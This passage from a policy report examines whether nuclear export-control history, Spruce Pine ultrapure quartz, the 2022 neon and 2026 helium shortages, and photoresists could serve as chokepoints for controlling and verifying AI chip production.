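Iraq exploited a gap in the trigger list by buying dual-use goods that the list did not cover and using them to make equipment that it did. German engineers also gave it competent help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive from 1978 to 1991 and did not notice. Foreign governments had suspected Iraq of wanting nuclear weapons since the early 1980s, but they missed its centrifuge programme until Iraq disclosed it during an IAEA inspection after the 1991 Gulf War. The dual-use list, created partly in response to this case, might have caught Iraq's purchases, but it was introduced after the war had ended the programme.

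### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Better control lists and stricter licensing could close many of these gaps. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that this would still not be enough, because nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or goods that exporters could realistically control.

His evidence is the history of about 20 national programmes. In his chapter, 17 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges began with small, simple machines, and 14 developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. (Jenkins's summary of the article gives the second figure as 13.) The early American and British programmes each had no more than 15 technical staff, who had essentially no experience with centrifuges, and each produced a design ready for mass production after about 15 months. Australia's team, which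 started with three people and never had more than six, took almost six years, the slowest independent programme on record. The average for all programmes with known dates was 25 months.

These figures are strong evidence that a country with ordinary engineering skills can develop a simple centrifuge, but weaker evidence of how soon it could have a bomb. The average includes only programmes that reached a working design, and it excludes the time needed to build a plant. Many of the countries, such as Britain, Sweden and Japan, also had far more industry than Libya did. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that weak institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

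Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all sought foreign help after starting their own centrifuge programmes, which seems odd if simple centrifuges are easy to build. Kemp argues that the help was often bad. A. Q. Khan's drawings were incomplete and described an advanced machine that was hard to make, so they probably slowed Pakistan down. Governments may also have overestimated the difficulty. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis told a Wilson Center audience that most Western experts considered centrifuges too complex until the mid-1990s. Such a mistaken belief can deter a government for a while, but export officials cannot count on it.

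Part of Kemp's argument does not apply to chips. He observes that bomb technology has stood still while countries' own abilities have grown, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). A country can pursue a bomb with a centrifuge design from the 1960s, but competing in AI takes chips that are good by current standards, which keep rising. Controls on the most advanced equipment should therefore lose effectiveness more slowly for chips, unless older chips turn out to be good enough for the uses the controls are meant to prevent.

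### Delay, cost and intelligence

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. As Jenkins summarises his view, they force a state to develop the technology itself and solve problems that a supplier could have solved for it. They can also prevent the state from obtaining high-performance centrifuges.

Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, makes a stronger case for controls. She argues that fewer countries get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers form a cartel, because buyers can't play them off against each other. In her view, this explains why there are nine nuclear-armed states rather than the 25 or more that some analysts once predicted.

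Kemp and Gheorghe count different things. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons, so the small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't show that a lack of equipment stopped the others. Jenkins gives more credit to the NPT, whose members benefit from their neighbours' restraint.

There is reasonable evidence that export controls delayed enrichment programmes. Foreign governments knew about the Pakistani and Iranian programmes early and used that knowledge to obstruct their purchases. Kemp accepts that this slowed both programmes, though it reversed neither. Iran took six years to go from buying designs to arranging to buy machines, which also suggests that controls caused delay, but poor designs could explain some of that time. Nobody has shown how much time the controls themselves added. There is less evidence that they raised costs. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond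 Nonproliferation*, writes only that such measures "may" raise the cost of a programme, and finds that they have little effect on newer suppliers such as North Korea.

The benefit with the clearest evidence is intelligence. Kemp's chapter describes how long several centrifuge programmes escaped notice:

| Country | Foreign source of help | How long the programme escaped confirmation |
|---|---|---|
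| Soviet Union | Captured German and Austrian scientists | About 34 years after its first large plant opened |
| China | None at the start | Almost two decades |
| Iraq | German engineers and dual-use goods | Until 1991 |
| Libya | A. Q. Khan's network | About 16 years |
| Iran | A. Q. Khan's network | At most six years, according to newspaper reports |

The Soviet Union and China left few purchases to trace. Libya's purchases exposed its programme. A US commission found that a disproportionate share of American intelligence on the programme concerned procurement, and that little or nothing was known about work inside the country. A member of the network that supplied Libya also led investigators to South Africa's secret centrifuge programme. Iraq was the exception. It bought a good deal abroad but escaped notice, at a time when nobody was sharing information about dual-use sales.

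Much of this information came from spies, and licence records alone would probably not have produced it. A drawback of collecting it was that Pakistan went on building its programme while American officials watched A. Q. Khan, who later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kemp adds that closing black markets may push future programmes to rely entirely on their own engineers, which would make those programmes harder to find.

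### When controls worked

Controls worked better on plutonium reprocessing plants than on enrichment equipment. In the 1970s the United States gave up its own reprocessing and discouraged other countries from starting. Kemp credits this voluntary effort with keeping several plants from being completed. The countries involved lost little, because reprocessing made almost no economic sense for nuclear power. Most reactors, however, need enriched fuel, so a country could give a good civilian reason for wanting its own enrichment plant.

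Export controls also require suppliers to agree. Kemp notes that the last government to join a suppliers' group can, until it joins, sell to customers the others refuse. Gheorghe expects such groups to weaken as rivalry between great powers grows. Chip controls have an advantage because very few companies make some of the inputs. But the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the nuclear suppliers' group together, whereas China is the main target of today's chip controls and itself requires licenses to export some chip materials.

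Licensing works best for goods with few innocent uses. An order for specialised enrichment equipment is suspicious if the buyer has no declared nuclear programme, but every fab has a good reason to order photoresist. A catch-all rule would not solve this, because it depends on someone already knowing about a suspect programme and on other suppliers accepting that assessment. For photoresist, the licensing officer would have to know which chips the buyer planned to make and trust the buyer not to switch to others later.

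Inspectors in the buyer's country can reduce that uncertainty. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can buy anything on the trigger list, with a later exception for India. Exporters therefore don't have to rely only on a buyer's promise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American chip controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use the goods after a sale, but don't provide a way to do it.

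*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, governments allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to comply with a future verification system. A supplier could go further and make acceptance of inspections a condition of each sale. Nuclear suppliers adopted that condition 17 years after Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts in Europe.

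## Ultrapure quartz

A supplier can attach conditions to a sale only when buyers have few alternatives, which seems to be the case for high-purity quartz. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, supply most of the sand for the crucibles in which silicon crystals grow, and both mine it around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

### From ore to crucible

Crystal growers work under argon to limit the oxygen that molten silicon picks up from the crucible, as *Semiconductor core fibres* explains. Metals do more harm than oxygen. TOQUARTZ, a quartz vendor, warns that iron at 0.1 parts per billion in the crystal, or one atom in ten billion, can create defects that impair memory chips. The crucible can contain much more iron than the crystal, because only a thin layer of it dissolves and most of the metal stays in the melt as the silicon freezes.

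Crucible sand typically has to contain less than 20 parts per million (ppm) of metals, according to *Structural evolution of water and hydroxyl groups* (Gaweł, Ulvensøen and colleagues, 2020), a study of quartz for solar crucibles. The research team included staff of The Quartz Corp. Their purest Spruce Pine sand had about 17 ppm of trace elements, including 13 ppm of aluminium, 1.2 ppm of titanium, 0.2 ppm of iron, and 0.01 ppm each of copper and nickel.

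The ore is pegmatite, a coarse rock that also contains feldspar and mica. Processing plants crush and mill it, float off the other minerals in a froth, wash the quartz in hydrofluoric acid and heat it. The acid removes metals from the surface of the grains but reaches few of the atoms built into the quartz crystal. Gaweł and colleagues compared two sands, one washed with about three times as much acid as the other. It had much less calcium (0.5 ppm compared with 1.4) but only slightly less aluminium (13 ppm compared with 15). Longer washing therefore can't make up for poor ore. *Naturally occurring 32Si and low-background silicon dark matter detectors* (2017) likewise says that chip crucibles are made from the purest ores because purifying silica chemically is difficult and costly.

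The other problem is water trapped in tiny pockets in the quartz grains. In a hot crucible, it weakens the glass, which can then sag. It also forms bubbles that spoil the silicon. In the same experiments, some water survived heating to 600 °C. None remained after heating to 900 °C, but part of the water had reacted with the quartz to form hydroxyl groups, which also weaken the glass.

Crucible makers fuse the finished sand into a glass bowl. The largest in Momentive Technologies' *Quartz Crucibles* is about 91 cm across, with walls roughly 2 to 3 cm thick. A crucible for 300 mm chip wafers may last for one ingot pull of 60 to 100 hours, according to TOQUARTZ. By then the wall has thinned and partly crystallised, which rules out a second pull. If this vendor's estimate is right, a chip crucible yields one ingot, compared with about eight for a solar crucible.

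### How much comes from Spruce Pine

Nobody publishes an official figure for world production. The US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 ppm of impurities. American producers sold or used about 100,000 tonnes of it in 2025, a figure rounded to the nearest 100,000 to protect company data. Prices ranged from $500 to $12,000 a tonne, so the total probably includes a lot of quartz that crucible makers would reject.

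Estimates of Spruce Pine's share differ partly because they measure different things. NSDPI puts it at about 70 per cent of all high-purity quartz, and Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* at more than 80 per cent. The American Ceramic Society estimates that Spruce Pine supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the quartz used for crucibles. *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, an analysis by Chen, Thomas and Johnson for the commodities consultancy CRU, attributes about 85 per cent of 2023 shipments to China's Pacific Quartz and the two firms at Spruce Pine, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, so Spruce Pine's share of that wider market must have been below 85 per cent. But it finds that only the two Spruce Pine firms can make the premium grades economically and at scale.

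A looser definition gives very different figures. *Study on Process Optimization and Mechanism of Quartz Sand Acid Leaching* puts world consumption of high-purity quartz at 3.6 million tonnes in 2024. American sales that year were about 200,000 tonnes, which would be under 6 per cent of that total. Any agreement covering crucible sand would have to define it by limits on particular elements, because "high-purity quartz" is too vague.

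The most reasonable range for the United States' share of crucible sand is 70 to 90 per cent. The uncertainty hardly affects the concentration test, because even a 70 per cent share gives an index of at least 4,900 (70²), which is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Most of this quartz goes to solar companies. Chen and colleagues report that solar demand rose from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, while average prices rose from under $10 a kilogram to over $20. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026) puts chip-grade material at 2.4 per cent of the world's polysilicon, the refined silicon that growers melt in the crucible. Chips' share of crucible quartz should be higher, because chip crucibles wear out after fewer ingots. But even if chips needed eight times as much crucible as solar for each tonne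 of silicon, they would account for about a sixth of crucible quartz.

An embargo on crucible sand would therefore mainly affect solar manufacturers. Inspectors would also find it hard to identify a chipmaker's purchases, which could easily pass for a small part of the solar trade.

### Hurricane Helene

Spruce Pine already had a reputation as a single point of failure. Hunterbrook repeats an industry expert's claim, from Ed Conway's book *Material World*, that someone with a crop duster and the right powder could end world production of chips and solar panels within six months.

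Both companies shut down on 26 September 2024 because of Hurricane Helene. Floods and mudslides blocked roads and the power failed, but the plants had only minor damage. Two weeks later Sibelco announced that production and shipments were "progressively ramping up to full capacity", according to the news site techyes (2024). *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2025) records that both firms returned to full capacity in October.

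The stoppage caused no acute market problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stocks, which are relatively high because so few firms supply the quartz. They don't say how large the stocks were, and neither they nor the Geological Survey report any loss of wafer output. China had built too many solar factories, so prices collapsed in 2024, though less for the best grades. This makes it hard to tell whether the hurricane raised prices at all.

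Helene is good evidence that the industry can cope with a stoppage of a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence on the six-month claim, because the mines reopened long before anyone could have tested it, and they closed when solar demand was already weak. An embargo would probably last longer, but buyers who saw one coming could add to their stocks first.

### Synthetic silica

Many chip crucibles already contain a substitute for natural quartz. *Ultra-Low-Bubble-Density Quartz Glass* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic quartz powder is widely used to line natural-quartz crucibles for chip silicon. For chip uses, the powder must contain less than 0.1 ppm of metals. The lining touches the molten silicon, and the natural quartz forms the wall behind it. Momentive Technologies sells crucibles with and without a synthetic inner surface.

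This weakens the usual argument for Spruce Pine's importance, which depends on the purity of the quartz that touches the silicon. The natural quartz behind a lining mainly has to hold its shape, so a crucible maker might be able to use somewhat less pure sand there. This is an inference, and a wafer maker would want to test such a crucible thoroughly before relying on it.

A crucible made entirely of synthetic silica would need no mined quartz. The main technical obstacle is bubbles, which form because the powder's pores hold water. Lee and colleagues, who include an engineer from Samsung, made their powder from fumed silica and other chemicals bought in South Korea, and it contained 0.042 ppm of metals. Heating it in stages at 300, 700 and 1,200 °C left only 0.6 bubbles per cubic centimetre in the finished glass. Their glass samples, made in a 50 mm mould, were much smaller than a full-sized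 crucible.

Cost is the other obstacle. Goodin notes that cultured quartz, which factories grow as crystals for electronics, can replace high-purity quartz but rarely does because of its price. It cost about $200 a kilogram in 2025, compared with $12 for the most expensive natural grade. The quartz in a 60 kg crucible, for example, would cost $12,000 instead of $720. A solar company could hardly afford that, but a government determined to make AI chips could, because one ingot yields many chips. It is less clear whether factories could make enough cultured quartz.

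### Other deposits and China's finds

NSDPI lists notable deposits in Brazil, Canada, Greenland, Norway and Russia. According to TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World’s most Critical Quartz Mine*, the alternatives in Africa, Brazil and Russia do not match Spruce Pine. Chen and colleagues expect new suppliers to struggle for years, because comparable ore is scarce, mines take a long time to develop and customers are slow to qualify new sand.

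China has the strongest reason to try. In April 2025 its Ministry of Natural Resources announced more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz reserves in Henan and Xinjiang. If all of it were usable, it would meet solar demand at the 2023 rate for over 500 years, so quantity is not the constraint. In 2026 geologists reported that granites in Tibet had "considerable potential" to yield quartz above 99.995 per cent purity. *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China’s self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (Bela, 2026) reports that China still relied on imports, mostly from the United States.

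| Material | Impurities (ppm) | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce Pine quartz | Under 10 (Goodin); about 17 in one sand (Gaweł and colleagues) | In use for chip and solar crucibles |
| Synthetic powder | 0.042, metals only (Lee and colleagues) | This type is in use as a crucible lining |
| Henan and Xinjiang quartz | 20–50 (Goodin) | Initial tests |
| Tibetan quartz | Potentially under 50 (Bela) | Geological study |

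On these figures, the best Chinese samples are close in purity to the Spruce Pine sand that Gaweł and colleagues measured. Total purity is a poor guide to quality, though, because a few parts per million of aluminium may be acceptable where the same amount of iron would not be. A good laboratory sample also doesn't show that a mine can produce thousands of tonnes of the same quality.

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the Tibetan study gives evidence that a chip-wafer maker has qualified the new quartz. Pacific Quartz is already a large producer, but Chen and colleagues do not count it among the suppliers of premium grades. *Study on Process Optimization and Mechanism of Quartz Sand Acid Leaching*, which gives consumption figures for 2024, describes Chinese raw quartz as too impure for advanced chip uses and the market as heavily dependent on foreign supply. China will probably find it easier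 to replace American sand in solar crucibles than in chip crucibles.

American capacity is growing too. Sibelco has planned to invest about $700 million at Spruce Pine. In October 2026 the US commerce secretary said, without giving details, that the company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a quartz plant in North Carolina, according to RYT9's *Sibelco เตรียมลงทุนหลายร้อยล้านดอลลาร์ในนอร์ทแคโรไลนา*.

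### The American measures on polysilicon

The United States has recently tightened its import rules on polysilicon, which is melted in quartz crucibles, but not on the crucibles themselves. A proclamation that President Trump signed on 6 August 2026, effective 4 December, sets minimum import prices of $21 a kilogram for polysilicon and $100 for ingots and wafers, with separate minimums for solar cells and modules. Ingots, wafers, cells and modules also face a 15 per cent duty, with a lower rate for Britain (White & Case, *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action*, 2026).

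The aim is to revive American production. The US share of world polysilicon capacity fell from 50 per cent in 2005 to less than 2 per cent in 2024. The White House argues that producers need large solar sales to keep chip-grade polysilicon affordable, so the measure applies mostly to solar goods even though chips are its main justification.

The paperwork is about price, and in it an importer must certify that the first independent sale in the United States will be at or above the minimum, or that it falls under a contract signed before the proclamation. An importer that fails to file pays a duty equal to the full minimum price, and one that files materially inaccurate documents faces a permanent import ban.

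The measures do not generally require importers to trace the origin of their polysilicon. The rules cover imports from every country, although PV Tech's *US introduces 15% tariffs and minimum prices for polysilicon imports* reports that some observers had expected rates to depend on the country of origin. Origin matters in two cases. A manufacturer seeking a refund of duty on goods it later exports must use only polysilicon from listed trade partners. A company that promises to build an American plant may get better terms if its imports contain American polysilicon.

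The refund rule is the closest of these provisions to a chain of custody, because a company claiming a refund has to know whose polysilicon is in its product. However, the rule applies only to companies that want a refund. Nothing in the proclamation connects a shipment of polysilicon to the crucible that held it or to the chips made from it.

### How quartz does on the three tests

The supply of ultrapure quartz is highly concentrated, which would make it easier to monitor. It is one of the few chip inputs for which the United States could cut off most of the world's supply by acting against two companies on its own territory.

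Natural crucible sand has no cheap replacement today, but controlling its supply gives less leverage than the market share suggests, because buyers hold stocks and many chip crucibles already use synthetic silica where the requirements are strictest. Withholding quartz might delay a well-funded chip programme, perhaps long enough to matter, but would be unlikely to stop it.

Ultrapure quartz is easy to monitor at the mine but hard to track after it leaves. Sibelco's Spruce Pine operation consists of two orebodies, two mineral processing plants and two chemical plants, so a few inspectors could measure its output. At least one of the two companies sends its quartz abroad for more processing, and customs codes group it with ordinary sand and quartz, so a monitoring scheme would need a separate code for crucible grades. Even then, the records would end when the crucible is discarded, and the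 silicon crystal grown in it could become any kind of chip.

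## Neon, helium and other process gases

Neon and helium have few suppliers because both are by-products that only some plants have the equipment to collect, whereas high-purity quartz comes mostly from one place because of geology. Neon is a by-product of separating oxygen from air for steelmaking, and helium is a by-product of natural gas production. War disrupted neon supplies in 2022 and helium supplies in 2026. Both disruptions lasted much longer than the quartz stoppage at Spruce Pine, so they are better evidence of how chipmakers cope when a material runs short.

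### What the gases do

A DUV laser passes an electric discharge through a gas mixture that is more than 95 per cent neon. The ultraviolet light comes from short-lived molecules of argon and fluorine (193 nm) or krypton and fluorine (248 nm), and the neon helps transfer energy to them. The laser doesn't consume the neon, but impurities build up in the mixture, so the operator regularly replaces some of it or cleans it in a recycling unit.

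Air contains only about 18 parts per million of neon. Large air-separation plants can collect crude neon while making oxygen for steel furnaces, and specialist companies then purify the neon for lasers. Many Soviet steelworks had the necessary equipment, so Russia and Ukraine later became major suppliers, alongside China.

Fabs need helium cooling most during etching, when the wafer sits in a near-vacuum and loses heat slowly. The tool blows helium over the back of the wafer, according to an analyst in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026). Technicians also use helium to find leaks in vacuum chambers. They spray it around the outside, and a detector connected to the inside picks up any that gets through. Fabs can recycle much of their helium. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of what it uses, according to *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson).

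Chemical companies make the other two gases on purpose. Nitrogen trifluoride cleans the chambers where tools deposit thin films on wafers. The film also coats the chamber walls, and flakes would ruin later wafers. A plasma splits the gas into fluorine atoms, which turn the unwanted film into a vapour that pumps remove. Some systems split the gas before it enters the chamber and break up nearly all of it, leaving little to recycle. The main producers are in South Korea, Japan and China, and they also sell to makers of flat-panel displays.

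Tungsten hexafluoride supplies the metal for some of the smallest connections in a chip. It reacts with hydrogen on the hot wafer:

WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF

Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride gas to fill the narrow holes between the transistors and the wiring above them with tungsten, and hydrogen fluoride leaves as waste. Producers in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States make the gas from tungsten and fluorine. China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten. The producers get the fluorine from hydrogen fluoride, one of the chemicals that Japan restricted in 2019.

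### The neon shock of 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, supplied 45 to 54 per cent of the world's chip-grade neon, according to a Reuters calculation. Both stopped production after the invasion. Techcet, a market research firm, estimated that chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, or roughly 600,000 cubic metres. This is a tiny amount for an industrial gas, so even a small new plant could noticeably increase supply.

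Neon with a purity of 99.9 per cent cost about 400 yuan per cubic metre in China in October 2021 and more than 1,600 yuan by late February 2022. Russia, the other large source of crude neon, restricted exports of noble gases from the end of May. Even so, no major chipmaker announced that it had stopped production for lack of neon.

Chipmakers had some experience with neon disruptions before 2022, because prices rose by about 600 per cent around the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Afterwards they looked for more suppliers, and the laser makers Cymer and Gigaphoton found ways to use less neon and recycle it. In 2022 stocks covered the first weeks or months, and Chinese producers then replaced much of the missing supply.

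South Korea also built up its own production. In January 2022, a month before the invasion, the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC finished a plant at Gwangyang with a capacity of 22,000 cubic metres a year. The memory maker SK Hynix started using South Korean neon in April. By October it was meeting 40 per cent of its neon needs domestically, and it planned to reach 100 per cent by 2024. The switch was fast partly because the plant already existed. Richard Barnett of the supply-chain company Supplyframe estimated in March 2022 that starting production from scratch would take nine months to two years.

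Nobody has shown how much stocks, recycling and new suppliers each contributed. Demand for memory chips also fell sharply in the second half of 2022, which must have eased the shortage.

### The helium shock of 2026

The war that began in February 2026 cut off a third of the world's helium. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025, second only to the United States with 81 million (Aris, 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). The market initially had some spare supply, with annual supply of about 184 million cubic metres and demand of about 170 million, according to Edison's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*.

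Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas (LNG), and the helium that comes with it, on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked Qatar's export route. On 18 March missiles hit the gas complex at Ras Laffan and cut Qatar's LNG capacity by 17 per cent, possibly for up to five years, according to *Helium under pressure*, a report from the Qatar Financial Centre. The state gas company said the damage would reduce annual helium exports by 14 per cent.

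That lasting damage cuts supply by about 9 million cubic metres a year, less than the pre-war surplus of 14 million. Most of the shortage therefore came from the wider shutdown and the closed strait. Without Qatari helium, annual supply would fall to 121 million cubic metres, 49 million short of demand.

The shortage took weeks to reach Asia because containers filled before the war were still arriving. Helium travels as a very cold liquid, and a container can hold it for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and starts to escape. About 200 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East in March, so other exporters could not easily use them to ship more helium.

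Helium spot prices doubled within three weeks, but only about 2 per cent of helium normally trades on the spot market. Most users buy under long-term contracts, whose prices rose less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average increase of more than 30 per cent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

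Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. Petroni and Orru reported in June, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that chipmakers had stocks and contracts with several suppliers, and could pay more than almost any other user. Gas companies also drew on underground storage. A cavern that Linde opened in Texas in 2025 can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic metres). If it were full, it would cover the shortfall of 49 million cubic metres a year for about 21 months, but it was new and may have held much less.

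### China's export ban and the switch to American helium

In June the shortage looked as if it might end. A source told Reuters that the undamaged Qatari plants could return to full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But on 7 July a Qatari gas tanker was attacked in the strait, and no Qatari LNG cargo got through again until the end of the month (The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack*, 2026).

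On 10 July China banned helium exports with immediate effect. The notice named no destinations or exemptions, so it appeared to cover all shipments (Ma, *China issues temporary helium export ban as Iran war strains global supplies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the ban was temporary and meant to protect domestic supply. That explanation is plausible, because China imports more than 85 per cent of its helium (Nurmamat, *Helium squeeze*, 2026). Russia had restricted its exports in April for a similar reason. China exports little helium, so Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, expected the ban to have limited effect abroad (ABC News, *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking*, 2026).

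Taiwan was in a more difficult position. It bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea got about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026), which used customs data that combine helium with other noble gases. The switch took about four and a half months. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in all three places had avoided broad disruptions to production.

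Much of the extra American helium probably came from storage or other customers. Trivium China judged in *Beyond export controls* that no major exporter, except possibly Russia, could raise output much in the short term. Suppliers put chipmakers and hospitals first when they ration helium, so other users received less. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* describes research laboratories that could no longer count on deliveries.

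The shortage continued into the autumn, and spot prices had tripled by mid-October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). On 23 October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal financing and commits the government to monitoring the supply more closely (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). The United States had finished selling its federal helium system, including the national stockpile in Texas, only two years earlier.

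Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply was still cut off in early November. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, was restricting deliveries. A chemist interviewed for the article had not heard of any company closing a plant. A full recovery by December was unlikely, because executives had already warned that Qatar's gas output would take time to return to normal after the Strait of Hormuz reopened (Gnana, *Qatar LNG won't return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say*, 2026).

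In the spring, suppliers said that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months of helium in stock, according to Firstpost. Those stocks alone would have run out by about September, so during the shortage the two companies must have found new supplies, recycled more or both.

### How the two shocks compare

| | Neon, 2022 | Helium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | About half of chip-grade neon | About 30 per cent of all helium |
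| Prices | Fourfold rise in China between October 2021 and late February 2022 | Spot prices doubled by March and tripled by October |
| What made up the loss | Stocks, lower use, Chinese and South Korean producers | Stocks, recycling, American supply, cuts by other users |
| Time to switch | 2 to 8 months for SK Hynix to move 40 per cent of its supply | About 4.5 months for the United States to become East Asia's main source |
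| Effect on chip output | No major stoppage announced | No broad disruption reported |

Neon shortages were harder for chipmakers to manage than helium shortages in one respect, because chipmakers buy most of the high-purity neon. They had few other users to outbid, so they needed either new production or lower consumption. But neon comes from air, and any country with large steelworks can produce it. Only certain gas fields contain enough helium to be worth extracting, so a country without one can't solve a shortage by building a purification plant.

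Chipmakers could outbid other users for helium because they need only a modest share of it. Petroni and Orru report that about a quarter of all helium, or 43 million cubic metres a year, goes to chip companies. Without Qatar's output, the world would still have produced nearly three times that much.

Neither shock reduced the concentration of supply much. Neon purchases moved from Ukraine towards China, although new production in South Korea made its chipmakers less dependent on imports. Helium supply became more concentrated. The United States and Qatar produced about 42 and 33 per cent of the world's helium in 2025, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country of at least 2,900. Without Qatar's output, and with other countries' unchanged, the American share would be about 63 per cent and the index at least 4,000. As East Asian chipmakers became less exposed to war in the Gulf, their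 exposure to US government decisions grew.

These shocks are weaker evidence about a deliberate embargo, because in both cases every chipmaker could still bid for the remaining supply. An embargo would exclude one country's fabs however much they offered, though they might still buy through intermediaries. A helium embargo would also need Russia's cooperation, and Russia, which already faces American and European sanctions on its own exports, would have little reason to help.

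### What gas purchases reveal about AI chips

A regulator who knew exactly how much helium each country bought would learn little about AI chips. Estimates of the whole chip industry's use differ widely. Petroni and Orru's source gives a quarter of world demand, while *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent. On demand of 170 million cubic metres, the lowest estimate is about 17 million and the highest about 43 million. The output of AI chips could change a great deal without moving the total outside that range. Hospitals, rocket companies and laboratories use much of the rest, and a chipmaker could disguise its purchases as theirs.

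Recycling makes purchases even less informative about a fab's output. A fab that recovers 80 per cent of its helium has to buy 20 units for every 100 it uses. If it raises recovery to 90 per cent, it has to buy only 10, so it could double its wafer output without buying more helium. An inspector who saw only the sales records would not detect the increase.

Neon is more closely tied to chipmaking, and a country that bought large amounts of laser-grade neon would probably have DUV machines. But those machines print every kind of chip, and neon use also depends on how many layers a fab prints with DUV and how often it replaces the laser gas. Display factories further complicate the monitoring of nitrogen trifluoride because they can legitimately buy large amounts.

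### The three tests, gas by gas

Before 2022, one country supplied about half of all chip-grade neon. DUV lasers still have no practical alternative to the gas, but new sources can come into use within a year or two, and recycling stretches existing supplies. Cutting off neon might therefore delay an unprepared chip programme by months. It would affect China less because China is a major producer. Neon sales records could help confirm that a country has working DUV lasers, but they would not show what it prints with them.

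Helium supply is also concentrated in a few countries, and helium is hard to replace for cooling wafers. Marketplace notes that neon could replace it, but at a much higher price. Because chipmakers can recycle helium and afford to pay more for it, it is a weak means of control unless nearly all exporters cooperate. It is the least useful of the four for verification because it has so many users outside chipmaking.

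A handful of chemical companies in several countries make nitrogen trifluoride, which fabs use to clean chambers. Fabs can clean some chambers with other fluorine gases after qualifying the new process. Inspectors could measure output at the factories that make nitrogen trifluoride, but they could not easily tell how much of it went to chips and how much to displays. The gas is a potent greenhouse gas, and the small amount that escapes might help reveal a hidden fab, but it would not show whether the fab made AI chips.

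Tungsten hexafluoride is the most promising of the four gases for monitoring. It also has few producers, and most of it goes to chipmakers. Some chipmakers are starting to use molybdenum instead of tungsten in certain layers, but each change requires new equipment settings and long testing. The tungsten remains in the chip, so an inspector inside a fab could in principle compare the metal delivered with the metal on the wafers. However, much of the gas goes to waste, and flash memory for phones and laptops also uses a lot of tungsten, so purchases of the gas indicate chipmaking in general better than AI chip production.

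## Photoresists and packaging film

Photoresists are harder to substitute than neon, which can come from any plant that purifies it well enough for a DUV laser. Each resist is a mixture its maker has adjusted to one kind of light and often to one customer's process. Japanese companies make most of the advanced grades. The Japanese food maker Ajinomoto supplies nearly all the insulating film in the packages of advanced processors.

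### How a resist records a pattern

Most advanced fabs use chemically amplified resist, which consists mainly of a polymer, a solvent and a photoacid generator, a compound that can release acid. A machine drops the liquid onto a spinning wafer, where it spreads into a thin film, and heat drives off most of the solvent. In DUV lithography, the acid generator absorbs the light and releases acid. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a report for Mizuho Bank, explains that an EUV photon instead knocks an electron out of the polymer, which sets off a chain of collisions. Acid forms when an electron that has lost most of its energy hits an acid generator.

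At this point the exposed areas contain acid, but the polymer has hardly changed. The fab bakes the wafer, and the heat lets the acid break bonds in the polymer, making it soluble in an alkaline developer. The acid survives each reaction, so one molecule can break many bonds, which is the amplification. The developer then washes the exposed areas away.

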